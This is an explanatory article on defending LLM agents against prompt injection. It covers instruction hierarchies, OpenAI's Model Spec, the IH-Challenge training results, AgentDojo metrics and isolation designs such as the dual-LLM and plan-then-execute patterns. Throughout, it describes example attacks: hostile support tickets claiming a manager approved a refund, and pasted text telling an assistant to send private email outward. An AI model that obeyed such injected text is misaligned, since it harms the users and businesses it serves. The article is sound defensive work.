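# Privilege separation in LLM agents: keeping retrieved content from changing role, tools, safety rules or output format

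## What retrieved text can change in an agent, and what should stay fixed

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent reads web pages, emails, files and tool results, any of which strangers may have written. Privilege separation is the principle that such text may inform the agent's work but may never change its role, the priority of its instructions, its tools, its safety rules or its required output format. Operating systems have applied a version of this principle for decades, but it is harder to apply in agents because the developer's rules and the strangers' text reach the model through the same channel.

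A support agent at an online shop, for example, might be able to search the shop's help pages, draft replies and issue refunds, with a human's approval needed for refunds above a set limit. For each ticket, it must return its answer as JSON, a text format that other programs can parse, with one of five categories (such as billing or delivery) and one of three urgency levels. The user is the employee who asks the agent to handle a ticket, not the customer who wrote it. The ticket is untrusted content, meaning text that the agent reads but that neither its developer nor its user wrote as an instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company LaunchSafe, defines untrusted content in much the same way. It also includes sources that are easy to overlook, such as the outputs of other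 agents and the agent's own stored memory.

### How the ticket reaches the model

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a context. The context is a running record of the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every tool call and result so far. At each step the model receives the whole context and returns either a tool call or a final answer. If it returns a tool call, the software around the model runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This software is the orchestrator, which some papers call a harness. The model only produces text, so a refund, for example, happens when the orchestrator finds a tool call in that text and executes it.

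OpenAI's harmony format, published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows how an orchestrator puts a request together. Every message has a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that labels where the text came from. The system message holds the model's identity, the date and similar settings. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, along with definitions of the developer's tools and, optionally, the required output format. The user message holds the request, assistant messages hold the model's output, and a tool message holds what a tool returned. When instructions conflict, the model should rank them in that same order, with system at the top and tool at the bottom.

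The orchestrator then writes each message as a start marker, a header with the role, the content and an end marker. It joins the messages end to end and converts the result into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model processes. In the support agent's case, the refund limit, the definition of the refund tool, the employee's request, the customer's complaint and the markers all end up in one list of numbers.

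The May 2024 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, states that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it (OpenAI, 2024). An attacker who controls only the ticket therefore can't change the ticket's role, but the developer can still choose the wrong one. The Model Spec describes the user role as covering input from end users and as a catch-all for data the developer wants to supply. A developer who pastes the ticket into the user message gives a stranger's text the same rank as the employee's request, two steps above a tool result.

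Nothing in the model forces it to act on a label, even a correct one. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and Kim and colleagues point out that every one of those tokens can contribute to the output. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines instruction-data separation for single-turn models and gives a way to estimate it without access to a model's internal states. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, the paper found that current models do not keep a usable separation and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably creates one.

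Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent role tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags, including one for the model's private reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in one of the gpt-oss models. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. The style of the text outweighed the tags, though activations are only indirect evidence about behaviour. This result comes from one conversation, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in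 other models.

### An old kind of attack without the old repair

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in content that another person's agent is likely to retrieve and follow. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model, but this attack doesn't require prompting the model directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. They argued that processing untrusted retrieved text with a model is comparable to running arbitrary code. The consequences they list include data theft, fraud, slanted summaries and injections that spread from one email assistant to the next.

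Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website builds a visitor's input into a database query and the database executes part of that input as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the developer fixes the structure of the query first, and the database engine then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They list a fix for each of the older three and describe the fix for prompt injection as "open".

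David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it suggests that an equivalent fix is coming. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. In an LLM, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detectors, training and special markings around data all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concluded that there is a good chance prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement about current models, but it suggests that developers waiting for an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries may wait a long time.

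A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using. A support agent is in the same position when it issues a refund. Its authority to issue refunds comes from the shop, but its reason for issuing a particular refund may come from the ticket.

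Hardy solved the problem with capabilities, which are separate grants of authority that a program must specify each time it acts. The compiler would have used the company's grant to write the statistics file and the user's grant to write the debugging output. The user had no grant for the billing file, so the compiler could not have written the debugging output there. David C doubts that a solution this clean will work for LLMs, and calls them "inherently confusable".

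Even if the deputy can still be confused, a developer can decide how much authority to give it. Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, turned this principle into a way of building software that they called privilege separation. Their main case was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Until then, the process that talked to the network also had superuser rights, so one bug in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. They split it into an unprivileged process, which handles all the network traffic, and a small monitor process, which performs the operations that require privilege. When the unprivileged process needs one of these operations, it sends a request to the monitor. The monitor checks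 the request against a table of what is allowed at that stage of the login, and shuts down if the request is not in the table. The unprivileged process never gets the server's private key and can only request a signature. Provos and colleagues found that the split prevented known vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after they built it.

That result appeals to people building agents because the defence worked without anybody having to recognise the attack. Applying it to agents isn't straightforward, however, because a single model call has no internal barrier like the one Unix keeps between the memory of the two processes. Kim and colleagues also observe that agents by default run as a single principal (one holder of rights) with access to every tool and all the data. That access does not shrink after the agent has read something hostile.

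### The five fixed things

In an agent, the principle protects five things. How well each is protected in practice depends heavily on whether it is set in code, which can enforce it, or only stated in the prompt, which relies on the model to follow it.

The agent's role is whom it works for and what it is there to do, as distinct from the message roles that label individual messages. The agent's role is normally defined only in the prompt. It has been violated when the agent begins to pursue a goal that the retrieved text supplied. For example, a hostile ticket might offer the support agent a new identity or assignment, so that it stops sorting complaints and starts gathering information for the customer.

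Instruction priority determines whose instruction counts when two conflict. The orchestrator's code attaches a role to each message, and the model has learned in training how much weight to give each role. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. It is violated when the model treats text from the bottom of the ranking as if it came from the top. For example, the ticket might claim to speak for the shop's management or imitate a developer's message. This failure is hard to detect from the orchestrator's side because the ticket would still be labeled "tool".

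An agent's tools are described in the prompt and implemented as functions in the orchestrator. A ticket can describe a tool that nobody built, but an orchestrator that runs only the functions on its own list will reject the resulting call. More commonly, a ticket leads the agent to misuse a tool it does have, for example by issuing a refund that the complaint doesn't justify or sending a reply that contains the shop's internal notes. So the developer has to fix the list of tools, and someone also has to decide when each tool may run and with what arguments.

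Safety rules, such as a refund limit, apply even when the agent's user asks for something else. A developer can put the limit in the prompt, in code or in both. If it is only in the prompt, a ticket containing a made-up exemption, or a claim that a manager has already approved the refund, will sometimes get the model to break the rule. If the refund function itself checks the amount and holds anything over the limit for human approval, the money isn't sent without that approval, even when the model believes the ticket. Code enforces only the rule that somebody wrote, so a limit on the size of each refund doesn't prevent the agent from issuing many smaller ones.

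The output contract is the form that the answer must take. The developer usually states it in the prompt and has code check the answer before any other program uses it. An attacker could write a ticket to make the agent return free text instead of JSON, an extra field, or a sixth category, and the check would reject any of these. It would not reject a trivial complaint marked with the highest urgency level, because that answer follows the required format.

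The agent reads the ticket because the shop wants it to influence the category and the urgency. Ye and colleagues say tool output should be "incorporated, but never obeyed", and most of the difficulty lies in telling those two apart. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, where the attacker's text contains orders for the agent, from data injection, where the text contains no orders but supplies bad information that the agent acts on while trying to help. A customer who lies about a missing parcel is doing a mild form of data injection, a problem shops had long before they used agents. Privilege separation forbids the agent to obey the ticket. It can't ensure that the ticket is true, but it can limit which actions a false ticket can trigger.

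### How researchers measure a defence

Evaluating a defence requires at least two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack present. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

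*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that produces both, and much of the later work relies on it. It simulates an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has user tasks (pay this bill) and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals (send money to this account). The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which makes 240 cases in the workspace (40 × 6), 105 in Slack (21 × 5), 140 in travel (20 × 7) and 144 in banking (16 × 9), for 629 in all. The attack text goes in places that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email.

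When the agent has finished, code inspects the simulated world to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker's transfer went through. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using another LLM as the judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three figures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks solved with no attack present |
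| Utility under attack | Cases in which the agent solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects |
| Targeted attack success rate | Cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal |

A low attack success rate in these figures can mean that the agent is poor. In the original tests, on models from 2024, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked on them. The results also depend on the choice of test cases. In 17% of them, the tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, so a defence that only removes unneeded tools has no effect.

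Counting successes per attacker instead of per attempt can change the measured success rate more than either of these. Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent. A customer who can send a hundred tickets will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that "stops 99% of attacks" may therefore still let most such customers succeed.

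Researchers fix a static attack in advance, but they design or revise an adaptive attack against the particular defence they are testing. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack but is still weak. In their tests, a crude form of adaptation, choosing the best of four stock messages for each case, raised the attacker's success rate by another 10%. They designed AgentDojo as a framework that other people could extend with new attacks and defences. Narisetty and colleagues complain that later papers have mostly run its fixed set of injections and treated resistance to that known list as resistance to attackers.

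AgentDojo is still in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through its four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings, up from 629 in the original. AgentDojo percentages from different years may therefore have different denominators.

### Three positions

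People who accept all five protections still disagree about how to provide them. Some think developers should train the model to rank instructions by source, so that it declines orders that arrive in a tool result. Others think software around the model should enforce the protections, either by keeping untrusted content away from the model that chooses actions or by making every action pass a reference monitor, a check that runs outside the model. A third group thinks some attacks will always succeed, so developers should arrange permissions and approvals to limit the damage.

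## The case for training models to rank instructions by source

Telling whether a sentence in a support ticket is an order, a complaint or a quotation requires understanding it. Ordinary code can check the size of a refund or whether an answer is valid JSON, but it can't determine whether a shop would want its agent to act on a particular customer request. The model is the only part of the agent that interprets the ticket's meaning, so supporters of training conclude that the model has to learn which text has authority.

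An agent may need to follow an instruction in one task but ignore it in another. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature and expects it to follow the project's README file, its AGENTS file (guidance that programmers write for coding agents) and relevant code comments, even though all of these reach the model as tool results. The assistant would do its job badly if the orchestrator blocked every instruction in a tool result, but letting them all through would include any that a stranger had added to the project. A model can, at least in principle, distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore by considering what the user wanted.

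Training is also easy to adopt, because a developer can keep the same tools, prompts and orchestrator and switch to a better model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge*, a paper and training dataset from OpenAI, that their training made a model more resistant to prompt injection without any change to its system messages. They argue that one ranking can protect against several threats. A jailbreak (a user's attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules), an attempt to extract the system prompt and an indirect prompt injection all involve lower-ranking text overriding higher-ranking text.

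OpenAI does much of the training work but doesn't hold the strongest form of this view, which implies that a good enough model would need no other protection. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers around the model, and describes safety as much more than the model's behaviour.

### The rules that models learn

OpenAI sorts instructions into five levels of authority and gives a sixth class of text no authority at all.

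| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, and the system messages it adds |
| Developer | Instructions in developer messages, and some defaults |
| User | Instructions in user messages, and some defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults, such as tone, that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool and assistant messages, quoted or untrusted text in any message, images and other media |

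According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI renamed the top level from Platform to Root in September 2025 and moved it above System. The notes on later updates, the latest from August 2026, list no further changes to the levels, though they mention unspecified small edits.

The model first collects the candidate instructions, which are everything in the Model Spec plus any instruction in unquoted text in a system, developer or user message. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. Text without authority becomes a candidate only if a higher instruction allows it. OpenAI says lower-ranking text must also not affect how the model interprets higher-ranking rules, whether through commands, moral appeals, logical arguments or an invitation to play a different character.

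Quoted text has no authority in any message, so a developer who pastes the ticket into the user message can quote it to keep it from getting the user's rank. Quotation marks, YAML, JSON and XML all count as quoting, and OpenAI strongly advises developers to use a dedicated block for untrusted text when one is available. JSON and XML also require escaping, which replaces the characters a stranger could use to end the quotation early. OpenAI warns that without such formatting, it may be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish a stranger's instructions from the developer's.

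Users often paste text without quoting it, so the model should guess where the pasted text starts and treat it as quoted. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for help with an email summarising it. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for private data and send it to an outside address. The assistant should draft the summary, point out the strange instruction and ask whether the user meant it.

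Developers and users can delegate authority to text that has none by default. For example, a developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's communication preferences as quoted text and tells it to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the correct reply refuses it and includes the thank-you line. Delegation can therefore be partial, and the model has to distinguish style from substance, which would be hard to write into a parser.

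Delegation can also be implicit, as with the coding assistant and the README file. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions in a tool result that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state its assumptions prominently. It should also consider how much the user knows about the source and how much control they have over it. The model should trust an AGENTS file in the current project more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

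Even a source the user has named may have changed since they last looked at it. OpenAI describes a user who tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary policy updates with directions to weaken account security. The model should notice that these directions make no sense coming from an IT department and ask for confirmation before it changes anything. This requires knowing what IT departments normally do, which the model has learned in training.

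Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar list of parties whose instructions count, which it calls Claude's "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. The author of a web page or an email is not a principal, so Claude should treat an instruction in a document, search result or tool output as information to consider when it acts on its principals' guidance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on written procedure than the Model Spec does. Anthropic mostly explains the considerations it wants Claude to weigh, hoping that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself and to act well where rules would fail.

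Publishing such rules doesn't make a model follow them. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models actually behave. It says models may fall short because training lags behind an update, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour or can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. On OpenAI's own evaluation, compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so they don't show how often a model follows instructions from a hostile web page.

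### The support ticket under these rules

Suppose a ticket contains a report that a parcel never arrived, a request for a reply by email instead of by phone, a claim that a manager has already approved a refund above the limit, and an instruction to answer in free text. The orchestrator passes the ticket to the model as a tool message. A model that applies OpenAI's rules perfectly starts with the shop's instructions and the employee's request to handle the ticket, and does not yet treat anything in the ticket as a candidate instruction.

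However, the employee has implicitly given the customer some say by asking the agent to handle the ticket. The model follows the request for an email because it is relevant and harmless. It ignores the instruction to answer in free text, which conflicts with the developer's required output format. The claim about the manager might be true, but a mistaken refund is hard to recover, so the model asks the employee. It treats the story of the missing parcel as information that helps it choose the delivery category and an urgency level.

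A simple filter that deleted every sentence giving an order from the same ticket would remove the harmless request for an email and keep the claim about the manager, which contains no order. This is the best argument for leaving the decision to the model. But following the rules doesn't make the ticket true, so a model that follows all of them can still pay a lying customer a refund under the limit.

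### Teaching the ranking with examples

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of training a model to rank instructions by source. Its ranking put system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes two kinds of training example. In the aligned kind, a request with several parts is split into smaller instructions at different levels of the ranking, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the conflicting kind, a lower-level instruction contradicts a higher-level one, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Any instruction in a web page or other tool result is treated as conflicting. The aligned examples are necessary because a model trained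 only on conflicts could learn to ignore its users altogether.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) reduced the ranking to two levels, instructions and data, and gave each its own section of the input. Before the input reaches the model, code separates the sections with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples in which some data sections contained an extra instruction, but the correct answer always responded to the instruction section alone.

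Fine-tuning of this kind shows the model only the right answer. *SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), also shows it the wrong one. For each input x that contains an injected instruction, the training data has a preferred answer y⁺, which responds to the developer's instruction, and a rejected answer y⁻, which responds to the injected one. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the model to minimise

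−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns to avoid obeying the injection as well as to give the correct answer.

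Both methods teach the model never to follow instructions in the data section. That works well for the instruction to answer in free text, but it rules out the delegation that OpenAI describes. A coding assistant that treated the README file this way would ignore the project's conventions.

A marker at the start of a section also has a practical weakness: the model has to keep track of it over what may be thousands of tokens. Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style can outweigh role tags suggests that models don't do this reliably. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, mark every token instead. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Wu and colleagues learn an additional list for each role and add it to the embedding:

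input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

The word "refund" then enters the model as different numbers in the ticket and in the developer's message. Software outside the model assigns the role embedding, as it does message roles, so the customer can't change it, but a developer can still choose the wrong one.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples leaves the model exposed to attacks unlike those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Guo and colleagues identify three obstacles to using this method to teach an instruction hierarchy. A model may fail because the task is too hard, even though it ranked the instructions correctly. Many conflicts are subtle enough to need another LLM as the judge, and the model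 may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The model may also learn to refuse everything suspicious because doing so earns a good score.

Their definition of correct behaviour works down the ranking from system to developer to user to tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ overlap, Bᵢ is their intersection. Otherwise, Bᵢ stays the same as Bᵢ₋₁, and the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

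In the support agent's case, the developer allows five categories and three urgency levels, which makes 15 possible answers. Suppose the employee rules out the lowest urgency for this customer's tickets, leaving 10. If the ticket contains an instruction to answer in free text, none of the 10 answers satisfies it, so the model ignores it and can still choose any of the 10. But if the instruction is to assign the highest urgency, five of the answers satisfy it, and under this definition the model should choose one of those five.

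Under OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, a tool message has no authority, so a demand for the highest urgency is only information about what the customer wants. A model could satisfy the formal definition in *IH-Challenge* and still let customers set their own urgency, so that definition is looser than OpenAI's published rule for tool messages, which is where strangers' text arrives.

Each task in the dataset has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The high-priority instructions are easy to follow, such as including a certain word, keeping a PIN secret or returning valid JSON, so if the model fails, the lower-priority message probably misled it. The program checks only whether the response follows the high-priority instruction, so it remains valid whatever text fills the slot.

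An LLM wrote the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only tasks whose graders sorted those samples correctly, then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand. The tasks fall into four families. The first has a single constraint, and the second combines two to six. In the third, the model must find something in a message and report it in a strict format, such as naming the last city mentioned from a fixed list. The fourth contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. One example is a request for a password that is not confidential according to the higher-priority instruction.

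During training, a second model, the attacker, fills the empty slot. It has no safety guardrails, and its weights stay fixed. It proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained (the defender), and uses the grader's feedback to revise the message until it stops or reaches its limit on tests. The defender then answers the final message several times, the Python program scores the answers, and the training algorithm updates the defender. Because the attacker tests its messages on a defender that keeps improving, the attacks become harder as training proceeds. Training also included ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, so that the defender wouldn't lose its other skills.

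Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) had earlier used reinforcement learning in a similar way in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder*. They took instructions from IFEval, a benchmark with answers that code can check, and generated a lower-ranking instruction to contradict each one. Guo and colleagues argue that this method has harder underlying tasks, makes excessive refusal more likely and uses attacks that stay fixed during training.

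### What changed in GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on the dataset and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, where robustness is the share of cases in which the response satisfies the highest-ranking instruction despite a conflict. The table shows some of the individual results, and higher is better in every row.

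| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests in the style of the training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
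| GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat answers preferred over those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The first three rows come from conversations that people wrote to attack earlier OpenAI models. Since these differ from the training tasks, the gains suggest that the model learned something more general than how to protect PINs. The model also got better at following safety rules. With a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed about as helpful as before. Guo and colleagues think safety improved because an unsafe request is another lower-ranking instruction that conflicts with a higher one.

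The two prompt injection rows are the most relevant to an agent that reads untrusted content. The trained model resisted every attack in the internal test, a static set that includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark from 2024, training reduced the failure rate only from 12% to 9%. The internal result is good evidence that the training stops attacks like those in the set, but the smaller gain on the public benchmark is a reason not to assume the same improvement everywhere.

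The training made the model slightly worse at chat. Its answers beat those of the older o1 model less often, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, though it kept its scores in science and mathematics. Leaving out the harmless requests that look forbidden raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% but lowered helpfulness on the safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a developer who looked only at attack results would have chosen the less helpful model.

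They also tested methods that are applied while the model runs, without changing its weights. One repeats the high-priority instruction after the untrusted text, and another explains the ranking in the system message. Others ask a second model to judge the answer, rewrite it or pick the best of four. Several of these methods helped the original GPT-5-Mini. With the trained model, they added little robustness on the static tests and caused a larger loss of capability, and some made both worse. This supports the case for training, since a model that has learned the ranking seems to gain little from these methods.

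The adaptive tests were harder on the trained model. In one, 127 paid workers attacked versions of the model on the dataset's own tasks, revising their attempts as they went. For each model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually of $510. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of about 52, versus 33). The tasks mostly involved constraints such as keeping a secret or avoiding a word. None involved an agent using tools, so the paper's direct evidence on prompt injection in agents comes from the static internal test.

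In the other adaptive test, Guo and colleagues reversed the reward and trained an attacker against the finished model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed as training continued. They suggest training attacker and defender together, with more computing power for both, but leave this for future work. They also added an output monitor to the trained model, using a second call to the same model to check each answer for violations of the ranking. The monitor slowed the attacker's progress considerably and reduced the human attackers' success rate to 7.1%, the lowest in the paper against people who kept trying.

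## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

Guo and colleagues trained a model to rank instructions, but paid attackers still succeeded on 7.1% of tasks, even with an output monitor added. Supporters of isolation doubt that more training will bring such rates to zero, and they don't want an agent's safety to depend on it. They would keep untrusted text, such as a ticket, away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, because text can't mislead a model that never reads it.

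Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a defence that detects 99% of attacks still fails by the standards of application security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point to computer vision, where more than a decade of research has not stopped small changes to an image from fooling classifiers. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what more limited agents can do safely.

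Willison (2025), in his commentary on *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, makes the pessimistic assumption that anyone who gets text into a model's context controls everything the model then produces, including its tool calls. Under that assumption, a model that reads untrusted text, such as a ticket, must not have tools that can do harm. The model that has those tools must not read the ticket or any free text that the first model wrote after reading it.

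As with OpenSSH, this works without anyone having to recognise an attack. The separation can be even stricter here, because a model that reads the ticket doesn't need the ability to make requests, which OpenSSH's unprivileged process has.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and has the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could go rogue at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, acts as the orchestrator between them.

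Suppose a user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller an instruction to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The controller does this without showing the privileged model the text. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model. The controller stores the quarantined model's answer as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a reply that includes $VAR2, which the controller replaces with the summary when it displays the reply.

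The privileged model has handled the email without reading any of it. Willison allows one exception, for answers that code can verify, such as one of the support agent's five categories.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The user still reads a summary that an attacker may have shaped, and the attacker might use it to persuade them to copy private data onto a website. Displaying an image can leak data through the image's web address, so the controller has to restrict links and images too. And because the privileged model treats the user's input as trusted, hostile text that the user pastes in bypasses the protection.

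### What each design still lets through

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including Willison's, that all limit what untrusted content can do. They differ in how much influence remains.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted content can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
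| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results | What goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| LLM map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles results by name only | The values behind the names, including text the user will read |
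| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Values inside the program, and which of its existing branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The orchestrator removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can affect the first action, such as a database query, but not the later answer |

The action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, is the safest and the least flexible. For example, a shop's chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. A hostile request can still influence which action the model chooses, so every action on the list must be safe. The chatbot will also refuse reasonable requests that its developers didn't foresee.

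Map-reduce suits large batches. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks whether each file is an invoice. A hostile file can trick the model into classifying it as one, but its author could also have had a file included by sending a real invoice. Similarly, if the support agent sorted fifty tickets this way, text in a hostile ticket could raise that ticket's urgency rating without changing the other forty-nine. This protection requires either that ordinary code combine the answers or that a second model receive only answers that have passed a strict check.

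Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. For example, a user asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the orchestrator deletes the request from the model's context before the model presents the results. Willison found this pattern slightly confusing, but concluded that it should work if the returned data can't contain any of the original prompt.

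### Choosing the actions before reading anything

Plan-then-execute is the simplest of these designs that still lets an agent work with what it retrieves. For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to one call that reads today's entries and another that emails John Doe's address, with the body left blank until the entries arrive. A stranger who has put a hostile invitation in the calendar can change the email's text but can't add another call or redirect the email, because the model fixed the calls and the address before reading the invitation.

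How much protection a plan gives depends on what it fixes. In the schedule example, it fixes the recipient as well as the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that tidies files and whose plan fixes only the use of a search command and a move command. Text in one of the files could still cause the model to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive, because the plan doesn't fix the commands' arguments. For the same reason, a plan that names only tools does not protect against the 17% of AgentDojo cases in which the attack needs no extra tools.

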